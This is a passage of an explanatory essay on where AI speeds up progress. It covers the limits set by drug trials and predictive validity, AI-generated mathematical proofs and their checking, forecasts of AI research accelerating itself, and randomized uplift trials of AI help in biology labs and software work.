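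More recent figures also show that extra candidates do not automatically become medicines. The number of drugs in development has roughly doubled, while American approvals have stayed near 50 a year, according to Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers*. Formation Bio has a commercial interest in the later stages of drug development, but the approvals are public. In *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), David Shaywitz, a physician who has worked in the drug industry, compares the more than a million molecules known to act on some protein with the few thousand drugs on the market. He also reports an analysis by Daphne Koller, the founder of the AI drug company insitro, which found that just 37 targets accounted for about a quarter of the drug-target pairings in the 2024 pipeline. Companies favor those targets because they already have reason to believe in them. Koller thinks AI has made the field good at producing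 molecules that act on a chosen target, but that the target is often the wrong one.

### Predictive validity

Researchers choose which drugs to try in people based on tests in test tubes, cells and animals. The *predictive validity* of such a test is how well its results predict a drug's results in people. Scannell and Bosley measure it as a correlation, where 1 means the test ranks candidates exactly as trials in people would and 0 means it ranks them no better than chance.

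"When Quality Beats Quantity", a 2016 paper by Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley, models the search for a drug mathematically, varying the number of candidates tested and how well test results correlate with the drugs' effects in patients. Over much of the range examined, raising that correlation by 0.1, say from 0.4 to 0.5, improved the choice of candidates more than testing ten times as many. Good candidates are rare, so when a test is poor, most of the top scorers did well by chance, and testing more candidates mainly finds ones with luckier scores.

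In one version of the model, a tenth of all candidates were good enough to succeed, and four successive tests each passed only those that scored in the top tenth. When all the measures correlated at 0.9, researchers had to screen 22 candidates for each good drug they found, and 9% of their final choices were failures. When the correlation was 0.3, they had to screen about 739, and 52% of their final choices were failures.

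The model assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and drug companies rarely know the real correlations, so we can't use it to estimate how much any actual test could improve. It does show why an AI system that designs molecules a hundred times faster could have little effect if the tests used to judge those molecules are poor, but would be far more valuable if the tests are good.

Scannell and Bosley also offer a hypothesis for why productivity fell as tools improved. Diseases for which researchers have a good test tend to get good treatments, after which there is less reason to work on them. That leaves researchers with diseases whose tests predict poorly. If they are right, a field can keep improving its methods and still see its results decline.

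### What a 20% improvement is worth

Bender and Cortés-Ciriano (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, calculated where along this path an improvement in speed, cost or success rate would help most. They concluded that success in clinical trials matters most, and that choosing the right compound to take forward matters more than working faster or more cheaply. They observed that AI developers had concentrated on how to make a given compound and paid much less attention to which compound to make.

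Szalay's *AI in drug discovery*, an essay published by the OECD, draws on their figures. Cutting the failure rate by 20% at every step, for instance from 30% to 24%, would halve the total cost of a project. Szalay also adds up the savings from improving either the failure rate or the cost of each phase by 20%, whichever saves more, and gets slightly over $1 billion per new drug. Reducing failures usually saves more, although in the earliest phases it helps more to run fewer experiments. Szalay works for Turbine, a company that sells AI for drug discovery. The total also assumes that developers aim their tools where the savings are largest, which Bender and Cortés-Ciriano say they have not done.

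Cutting the failure rate by 20% helps more at a stage where failure is common. Suppose 15% of drugs fail in phase 1 and 60% fail in phase 2. A 20% cut in phase 1, from 15% to 12%, lets only 3.5% more drugs through. The same cut in phase 2, from 60% to 48%, lets 30% more through. Because phase 2 comes later, each failure avoided there also saves more money.

Bender and a larger group, including Shaywitz and Scannell, returned to the question in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in August 2026. They modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and probability of success throughout development. According to Shaywitz, improving the probability of clinical success had the greatest effect, especially around phase 2. Five years of progress in AI had not changed the earlier conclusion. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that the group called the evidence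 of clinical impact "disappointingly limited", although venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade.

Shaywitz attributes the mismatch to the availability of data. An AI system improves quickly when it gets fast, cheap and reliable feedback. Binding experiments produce many results quickly, while a trial may take years to show whether a drug helps patients. AI developers have therefore made the most progress on the steps where a further gain is worth the least. An outsider can expect to hear about more advances at those steps, because progress there is also the easiest to measure and announce.

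### How AI-discovered drugs have done in people

The most widely cited figures come from a 2024 analysis by the Boston Consulting Group. According to a summary by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, AI-discovered molecules had a success rate of 80 to 90% in phase 1 and about 40% in phase 2, which is close to the historical average for phase 2. *Digital Alchemy*, a review of machine learning in drug discovery, puts phase 1 success for other drugs at 40 to 65%.

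If both figures for AI-discovered drugs held up, the improvement in phase 1 would be useful. With no change at later stages, an 85% success rate in phase 1 would yield 1.3 to 2.1 times as many approved drugs from the same number entering trials. The improvement would also fit the account above, because phase 1 mostly tests whether a drug is safe and behaves as expected in the body. Those qualities depend on the molecule's chemistry, which AI models can learn from plentiful data. Whether the drug works against the disease depends on biology that the models have learned much less about.

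But according to ProMarket, the sample included only about two dozen molecules that had reached trials. Not all of those would have finished phase 2, and even if they had, a 40% success rate would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 25 to 60%. That range is too wide to tell whether AI has improved success in phase 2, left it unchanged or made it worse. The companies behind the first AI-discovered drugs may also have chosen easier targets than average, which would make their results look better.

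Individual drugs have failed for different reasons. IntuitionLabs's list of failures includes DSP-1181, which in 2020 became the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. Its developers dropped it two years later. BenevolentAI's BEN-2293 didn't work well enough in a trial that reported in 2023. Schrödinger stopped work on SGR-2921 in 2025 after the treatment caused two deaths. Most drug candidates designed without AI fail too, so we can't conclude much from a list of failures without knowing how many drugs started trials.

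The most advanced clear case of an AI-discovered drug is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a phase 2a trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more after 12 weeks than at the start. Insilico announced a phase 3 trial in July 2026 and dosed the first patient on 9 September, according to IntuitionLabs. The trial has no results yet. One success would show that an AI-discovered drug can get through phase 3, but not that such drugs succeed more often than others.

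Another drug, Takeda's zasocitinib, may reach patients sooner. It beat an approved competitor in a phase 3 trial for psoriasis, and the US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on it in the first quarter of 2027. Its discovery relied on physics-based calculations, so people disagree over whether to call it an AI drug, which affects any count of AI successes. As of mid-2026, according to the review *Computer-aided drug discovery*, no approved small-molecule drug clearly came from a discovery process led by AI from beginning to end.

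### Are the trials themselves the limit?

Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about the regulation of medicine, argues that even excellent science won't produce many more treatments while trials stay slow and expensive. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026), Teslo puts trials at about seven years and more than $1 billion per drug. One example is "baby KJ", an infant whom doctors saved with a gene-editing therapy made for that one child. The scientists know how to do the same for other children, but can't easily do it because manufacturing is expensive, partly due to regulation. Another example is Adaptimmune, a company that brought two therapies for rare cancers to market and then struggled to survive because of their development costs.

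Baby KJ's case is strong evidence that trials are the limit for personalized gene-editing therapies, because the scientific work is already done and the treatment still isn't reaching patients. Teslo also cites Eroom's law, the decline in drug productivity despite better laboratory tools. This is weaker evidence, because productivity would also have fallen if the tools were poor at predicting which drugs work in patients, as Scannell and Bosley propose.

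The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the opposing case in an interview. Patel said that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, and Amodei speculated that trials of drugs designed by better AI might take one year. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo calls this view common but flawed.

Patel's premise has good support. *Business Risk Mitigation in the Development Process* attributes 56% of failures in phases 2 and 3 to drugs not working well enough, and 28% to safety problems. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of drug-testing methods, reports that only about 10% of drugs that enter phase 1 win approval and that failures account for about 75% of development costs. If better prediction raised the share approved from 10% to 20%, the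 same number of trials would deliver twice as many medicines without any change in the rules. Trials would still be a bottleneck, but companies would waste less trial capacity on drugs that do not work.

Teslo's article contains some evidence for this reply. The decline in drug productivity appears to have eased over the past decade, and Teslo says one cause is improved predictive validity, partly from genetics. Another is that companies have moved towards cancers and rare diseases, where regulators often require less evidence because patients have few alternatives. Better prediction and lighter requirements may both have helped, but nobody has separated their effects.

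Amodei's suggestion about speed is harder to support. A more effective drug needs a smaller trial, which would take less time to recruit. By the usual statistical formula, a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. But doctors must still follow each patient until the outcome is clear, and Shaywitz notes that computing power cannot make a slow brain disease progress faster. If trials did shrink from 6.5 years to one, the 13.5-year path would take eight years, saving as much time as eliminating discovery and preclinical testing altogether.

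The two positions also depend on each other, because an AI system needs data from people to predict whether a drug will work in them, and much of that data comes from trials. Slow trials therefore hold back the predictions that would reduce failures. The main disagreement is over whether AI can learn to predict efficacy from existing data. Koller thinks it can't, because researchers have measured too little of the relevant human biology. On that view, trials and measurement have to improve before AI can do much about phase 2 failures. Robert Nelsen, an investor at Arch Venture Partners, told Primack and Rychlewski that the industry needs both more biological data and regulatory reform.

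Researchers could shorten this loop with biomarkers, measurements such as blood tests that show early whether a treatment is working. A reliable biomarker would let a company stop a bad drug sooner, and trials could be shorter if regulators accepted the biomarker as proof of benefit. Shaywitz, who once worked on biomarkers at Merck, recalls that managers wanted a lot of evidence before they would end a project because of one, and regulators ask for far more. Companies also have less incentive to validate biomarkers than to develop drugs, because they can patent a molecule and keep much of the profit, while a validated biomarker helps their competitors too. Public funders and disease charities may therefore have to pay for the work.

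## What happened in mathematics and AI research, where few steps are physical?

Mathematicians can prove a theorem without recruiting patients, building a factory or asking a regulator. If slow downstream steps delayed AI's effect on medicine, AI should have changed mathematics much sooner, and in 2026 it did. AI research is a less clear case because its product is software, which AI systems can write, but researchers have to test their ideas on expensive chips, and people disagree about how much that slows them down.

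### The results of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that OpenAI took down three papers the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used.

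Bigger results followed in November and December. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. That month an AI system run by the startup Physical Superintelligence also proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through and understood the proof. On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It constructed spaces that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, as GeekRadar explains in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

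### Why a checkable proof removes so many steps

It takes years of trials to find out whether a drug candidate works in patients, whereas a proof contains the evidence needed to check it. If the author spells out every step in a language such as Lean, a small program can confirm that each step follows from the ones before it. Anyone can repeat the check without knowing the subject.

Unless the checker has a bug, Lean has perfect predictive validity for whether the formal statement is true. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the theorem stated in ordinary mathematical language, but that usually takes much less work than following the whole argument.

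A low success rate is also more tolerable when checking is quick and reliable. About 10% of the drugs that enter phase 1 trials win approval, which is close to the 9% of problems on which OpenAI's model made headway. But a failed proof uses only some computing time, rather than the years of work a failed drug can take, so a developer can attempt thousands of problems and discard most of the attempts. In Scannell and Bosley's model of drug discovery, that strategy gains little when the test is poor, but a proof checker does not accept invalid proofs by chance.

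Being able to check a proof quickly lets mathematicians accept an AI's result sooner, and it also helped developers build an AI that could find the proof. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and is rewarded for the successful ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits this method with driving the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

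Many AI results still come without such a check. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with checkable proof code. That leaves roughly 400 manuscripts for people to read. If each took a week to read carefully, one specialist would need about eight years to read them all. A complete check in Lean would catch a sign error like the one that invalidated three of the papers, but a tired reader might miss it.

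### Is the goal proof or understanding?

If the outcome that matters is the number of open questions settled, then the search for proofs was a bottleneck and AI has greatly eased it. Many leading mathematicians reject that measure. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many areas, but object that companies treat solving them as the goal, when it is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

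The signatories argue that, in the past, whoever solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new method on the way. Other mathematicians then worked over the method in talks, discussions and simplifications until someone could write a textbook chapter that a student could follow. Some of the ideas became everyday tools decades or centuries later. AI has sped up the discovery of proofs, but the later steps still depend on people with limited time. The signatories complain that companies rush to announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly, isolated the new ideas or cited the earlier work. They write that AI's ideas "would never become fully alive" without mathematicians willing to take them further.

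In effect, the declaration says that the bottleneck has moved downstream. It also warns that a faster flow of true-or-false answers could do damage. It might, for example, make it harder to train students. Supervisors choose problems partly to build a student's skills, and a problem that AI has already solved is less useful for that. Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, similarly told the Korean reporter 정 (2026), in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, that students learn by getting stuck on exercises, and that a model that supplies one neat answer takes away the chance to see a problem from several sides.

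There is some evidence that the human steps are under strain. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm that finds the cheapest way to connect a network in time proportional to the network's size, without using randomness. The problem had been open for decades. Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the three said AI had generated the main ideas and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. Sang-il Oum, who leads a discrete mathematics group at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, told 정 that more and more papers come from people without mathematical training who used a model to settle a small question. Some of these people do not understand what they have submitted, and the papers are often very hard to read. Such a paper now takes its author little effort, but a specialist needs as much time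 as before to judge it.

Credit is now disputed too. In August, Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) described a disagreement over whether the company had met academic standards. OpenAI said it took responsibility for the correctness of its results and would make small updates to the paper. One critic, Fournier-Facio, replied that a company taking part in high-level research should meet the same standards as everyone else. Citations show where a method came from, which readers need to know to understand it. They also reward people for the slow work of developing and explaining ideas, so missing citations could worsen the shortage of such work.

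All of this evidence consists of testimony and examples. Nobody seems to have measured how long AI proofs take to reach textbooks, or whether mathematicians understand their subject less well than they would have without AI. The medallists know a great deal about how mathematical understanding forms, but they also have a profession to protect. More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, which shows that the worry is common but doesn't test whether it is justified.

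Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, has the opposite interest and predicts that the objections "will not age well". In a reply published in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Nguyen argues that mathematicians have changed what they count as understanding before. For example, they accept the classification of finite simple groups, although its proof covers thousands of pages and decades of work, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen grants that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces. Both sides agree that people still have to interpret the proofs, but they disagree about whether a growing backlog of uninterpreted proofs is a harm or a normal stage in the subject's history. AI may also help to clear the backlog, and the medallists themselves say that it could speed up genuine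 study.

A company laying cable will hardly notice the improvement in practice, because older methods for the network problem were already almost as fast. An outsider who asks whether the algorithm matters will get different answers from a theorist and a network engineer, and both could be right.

### How AI research could speed itself up

Better AI can help researchers build still better AI, a process often called recursive self-improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when this process would keep accelerating without extra people or chips. Their central quantity is *algorithmic efficiency*, which rises when developers need less computing to train a model of a given ability. By one simple measure, the training needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

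Efficiency feeds back on itself in two ways. Past discoveries make the next ones easier or, more often, harder, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Higher efficiency also produces more capable models, which then help to find further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues call this second route the core feedback loop. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The total strength of the feedback is

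E = a + (b × c)

Here a is the direct effect of current efficiency on the pace of new improvements, b is the effect of model capability on that pace, and c is the effect of efficiency on capability. The effects within each loop are multiplied, and the results are then added across loops.

Progress accelerates by itself when E is greater than one. When efficiency is 1% higher, improvements have to arrive 1% faster to keep the percentage growth rate steady. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.5, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5. E is then 0.9, so efficiency keeps rising but by a smaller percentage each year, unless companies add researchers or chips. If AI became more useful in research and b rose to 1.2, E would be 1.1 and growth would speed up even without more researchers or chips.

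Economists have found that the direct effect is well below one in industries from farming to semiconductors, which is why steady progress there has needed ever more researchers. The case for runaway AI progress therefore depends mostly on the core loop. Even fully automating AI research would not guarantee runaway progress, because in the model, ideas could get harder to find faster than the machine gets better at finding them. This contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion.

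Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate how close the industry is to self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents launched. If the gains compound, productivity doubles after about eight points at 9% and after about five at 15%. The gain per point was below the threshold in September 2026, but it had been rising. The 9% estimate relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, which can differ from what trials measure, so the true figure could be noticeably higher or lower.

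### Is computing power the limit?

The core loop weakens if AI makes one input to research abundant while another stays scarce. Cunningham and colleagues list several inputs that might run short, including human judgement, training data and the chips that run the AI systems doing the research. The most contested is the computing power that companies use for experiments. An AI system can propose a thousand changes to a training method in an afternoon, but somebody has to train models to test them, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

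Those who expect computing to limit progress point out that AI companies already use much of their computing for experiments. Algorithms have improved while computing grew quickly, so nobody knows how fast they would improve without that growth. Electricity, capital and the time it takes to build chip factories may all slow the growth of computing in future. If they are right, unlimited AI researchers would add little to a company's progress, because most of their experiments would have to wait for chips.

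The opposing argument is that better researchers need fewer experiments. They choose more informative ones, catch bugs before a run starts and learn more from small models. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. And if AI raises economic output, the extra output can pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this additional feedback loop in their fuller models.

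Both sides accept that experiments need computing, but they disagree about the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labour. In the two-input formula given earlier, that elasticity determines whether unlimited labour would only double the pace of research or multiply it many times. AI companies have expanded their research staff and their chips together, so their history provides little direct evidence of what happens when only labour becomes plentiful.

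### What the task figures measure

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of AI's use inside an AI company. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. A November sequel of the same name estimated that, of the tasks given to OpenAI's agents that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) contrasts the 79% success rate at monitoring training runs with the 25% rate at writing the complex code that serves finished models to users. If failures were independent, agents would complete both tasks unaided in about 20% of projects that needed one of each.

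METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation. They did much worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

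OpenAI's agents fail at about half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, while the best model METR has tested succeeds at about half of its 27-hour tasks. The models differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the tasks. METR's have clear instructions and a score at the end, while OpenAI's come from everyday work, with half-explained requests and unfamiliar code. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at a stricter standard, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The horizons Naam estimated from test scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for comparable models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's numbers imply that in September, OpenAI's agents were 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

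Naam concludes that well-known forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. That seems right about the level of ability, but it is less clear that progress inside the companies is slow, because OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Naam replies that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short time for judging a trend, and some of the tasks agents failed may have been impossible, an objection Naam also discusses.

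The speed of the trend is better established than the horizons themselves. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and that METR had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the older analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, so equal multiples need not represent equal progress.

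### From tasks to the overall pace

Even perfect measurements of how agents perform on individual tasks would not show how fast AI research as a whole moves. Suppose that tasks of two to four hours take up 30% of a researcher's time, and that agents complete 46% of them without taking any of the researcher's time. By Amdahl's law, the researcher then works 1.16 times as fast. If the researcher also spends a quarter of each task's normal time briefing the agent and checking its work, whether or not the agent succeeds, the speedup falls to 1.07.

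The real figure could be higher, because researchers can use agents to run experiments they would never have had time for. It could also be lower, because people probably give agents the tasks they expect agents to manage, in which case 46% overstates success across all tasks of that length. Some of the work that matters most, such as deciding which line of research to drop, also does not come in two-to-four-hour pieces. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind its task measurements because AI research has "many potential bottlenecks". Its staff still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

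A more direct approach is to measure the pace of progress. METR did this in a study of Anthropic, with access to the company's internal data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the conclusions. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. One researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

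This is the best public evidence that computing power is not yet a tight limit, but outsiders can't check the part relevant to the dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The public case relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index and similar scores, so doubts about how well tests reflect real work also apply to it.

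Even a doubled pace would not show whether progress would keep accelerating. A company can work twice as fast as before and then stay at that speed if each improvement adds too little to bring the next one sooner. A bottleneck could also appear at four times the old pace even if there was none at twice.

### What sets these fields apart

| | Drug discovery | Mathematics | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
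| How people learn whether an idea works | Trials in patients, over years | Reading, or a proof checker | Experiments on chips |
| What a failed attempt uses up | Years of work and scarce trial places | Computing time | Computing time, sometimes a great deal |
| Who decides what happens next | Regulators, then doctors and insurers | Other mathematicians | Mostly the company's own staff |

Chips and drug trials both place physical limits on progress. A shortage of chips limits how many experiments a company can run at once, but the company can ease it by buying more chips or using its existing ones better. A trial of a drug for a slow disease takes years, no matter how many other trials run at the same time. More spending can therefore speed up AI research somewhat, but can do little to speed up medicine. Even in AI research, the gain is limited by how fast manufacturers can supply chips and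 utilities can supply power.

Cunningham and colleagues expect that political and regulatory constraints could slow the deployment of AI considerably, even if the technical conditions for self-sustaining growth were met. They add that a fast feedback loop inside AI laboratories might improve only "narrow" abilities, such as optimising training code. The wider economy depends on broader abilities, so in that case AI research could accelerate sharply while hospitals and building sites changed at much the same rate as before.

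### Two forecasts

Forecasters disagree about how far the experience of mathematics will carry over elsewhere. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, and cites the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason.

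The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

The two are partly forecasting different events. Patel's dates are for AI reaching a level of ability, while full automation also requires people to use it. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, companies may keep employing people for work that AI could do, because of regulation or slow adoption. Erdil also gives a 20% chance of so large a change within about two years, which is high enough to take seriously.

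The remaining disagreement is about whether AI research resembles mathematics. Mathematics shows that AI can go from useful to world-class very quickly once it has a fast and reliable check on its work. Parts of AI research have such a check, for example whether a change makes training cheaper, and the comparison works well for those parts. It is weaker for choosing research directions, where METR's models did badly and feedback can take months. Patel's forecast for every field by 2030 relies most heavily on the comparison, because it includes medicine and other fields where the check is a slow trial. Good evidence for the shorter forecast would be laboratories continuing to accelerate while their supply of chips grew no faster than before. An acceleration that faded whenever chips ran short would favour the longer forecast.

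## What do trials find when people are given the new ability?

METR's time horizons describe what a model can do on its own. In most fields people still do much of the work, so an outsider also needs to know how much better they do it with a model's help. An *uplift trial* measures this. Researchers randomly choose who gets the AI tool, give everyone the same task and compare the results.

Random assignment matters because people who take up a new tool tend to differ from those who don't, as AlphaFold2's users probably did. Assigning the tool at random spreads talent and enthusiasm about evenly between the groups, so a large difference in results probably comes from the tool.

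A trial can also measure something closer to the outcome than a benchmark does, because people in a trial have to understand the model's answers, notice when they are wrong and act on them. A benchmark doesn't test whether people can do this, and if they can't, the model's knowledge doesn't help them.

### 153 novices in a biology laboratory

The largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that model the production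 of a virus, using harmless materials. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The models included OpenAI's o3, which had outscored nearly all the virologists on the troubleshooting test mentioned earlier. If test scores directly predicted laboratory performance, the AI group should have done far better.

People with AI did not complete all three core tasks more often than people without it, which was the outcome Hong and colleagues had decided in advance to measure. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but chance could still explain a gap of that size. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was 79.7% to 62.5%, which is harder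 to attribute to chance. However, people chose whether to keep attending, so random assignment gives this comparison less protection against other differences between the groups.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. Under this model, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier lies between 0.74 and 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, although the probability that it helped at all is about 86%. This analysis deserves less weight than one planned in advance, but other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates.

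### Where people stopped

Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A further analysis that allowed for this estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people progress, depending on the task.

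An invented example shows why such records are useful. Suppose 100 people in each group attempt a job with four steps.

| People who have completed | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 80 | 95 |
| Step 2 | 60 | 85 |
| Step 3 | 40 | 70 |
| Step 4 | 5 | 5 |

AI made no difference to the number of completed jobs, although a written test covering the first three steps might suggest a large effect. The table shows why the two measures could differ. AI brought many more people to the fourth step, but almost all of them got stuck there. This is also a reason to watch the next model, because if it let half of the people who reach the fourth step finish it, completions in the AI group would rise from 5 to 35.

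Such records still need careful reading. AI may lower the pass rate at the fourth step by helping weaker candidates reach it. The records also don't distinguish people who ran out of time from people who got stuck. In the real trial, people could choose which tasks to attempt, and some tasks opened only after they had finished others, so Hong and colleagues could not cleanly separate AI's effect on each task from these other influences.

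In a task that depended on choosing the right materials, the AI group submitted requests sooner but asked for the correct items about as often as the other group, because the models frequently gave wrong details. Accuracy seems to have limited the AI group more than speed did in that task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because novices needed to watch someone do the work. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

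### Why nine completions settle so little

When planning their trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of people would finish the core tasks without AI and 40.4% would finish with it, a difference that a trial of about 150 people would detect nine times in ten. The work proved much harder than they or the experts who forecast the result had expected. There were only nine completions in total, and two more in the AI group would have put it ahead.

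The researchers calculate that, at the 6.6% completion rate they observed without AI, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Doubling the odds would raise completion to about 12.3%. A trial like this would miss an effect that large nearly two times in three.

Suppose someone thought beforehand that such a doubling was as likely as no effect, and then learned only that the trial had found no significant difference. If the trial had a 36% chance of detecting the doubling, that result should lower the probability they give the doubling from 50% to about 40%. If the trial had a 90% chance, the same result should lower it to about 10%.

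The trial also left out some steps. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. Even a high completion rate would not have shown that novices could do the whole job by themselves.

### Experienced programmers in early 2025

METR ran an uplift trial with people at the other end of the skill range (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It paid 16 software developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. Randomizing jobs rather than people let METR compare each developer's work with and without AI.

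Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2 to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

This gap should make an outsider cautious about testimonials, even from honest, skilled users. The developers had done the work themselves, and many had recorded their screens, but they still got the direction of the effect wrong.

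*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found the opposite. Programmers asked to write a simple web server finished 55.8% faster with an AI assistant. Both results can be correct because the tasks differed. The web server was a small, self-contained job of a kind that had probably appeared many times in models' training data. The projects in METR's trial averaged over a million lines of code, had strict standards, and were already familiar to the people working on them.

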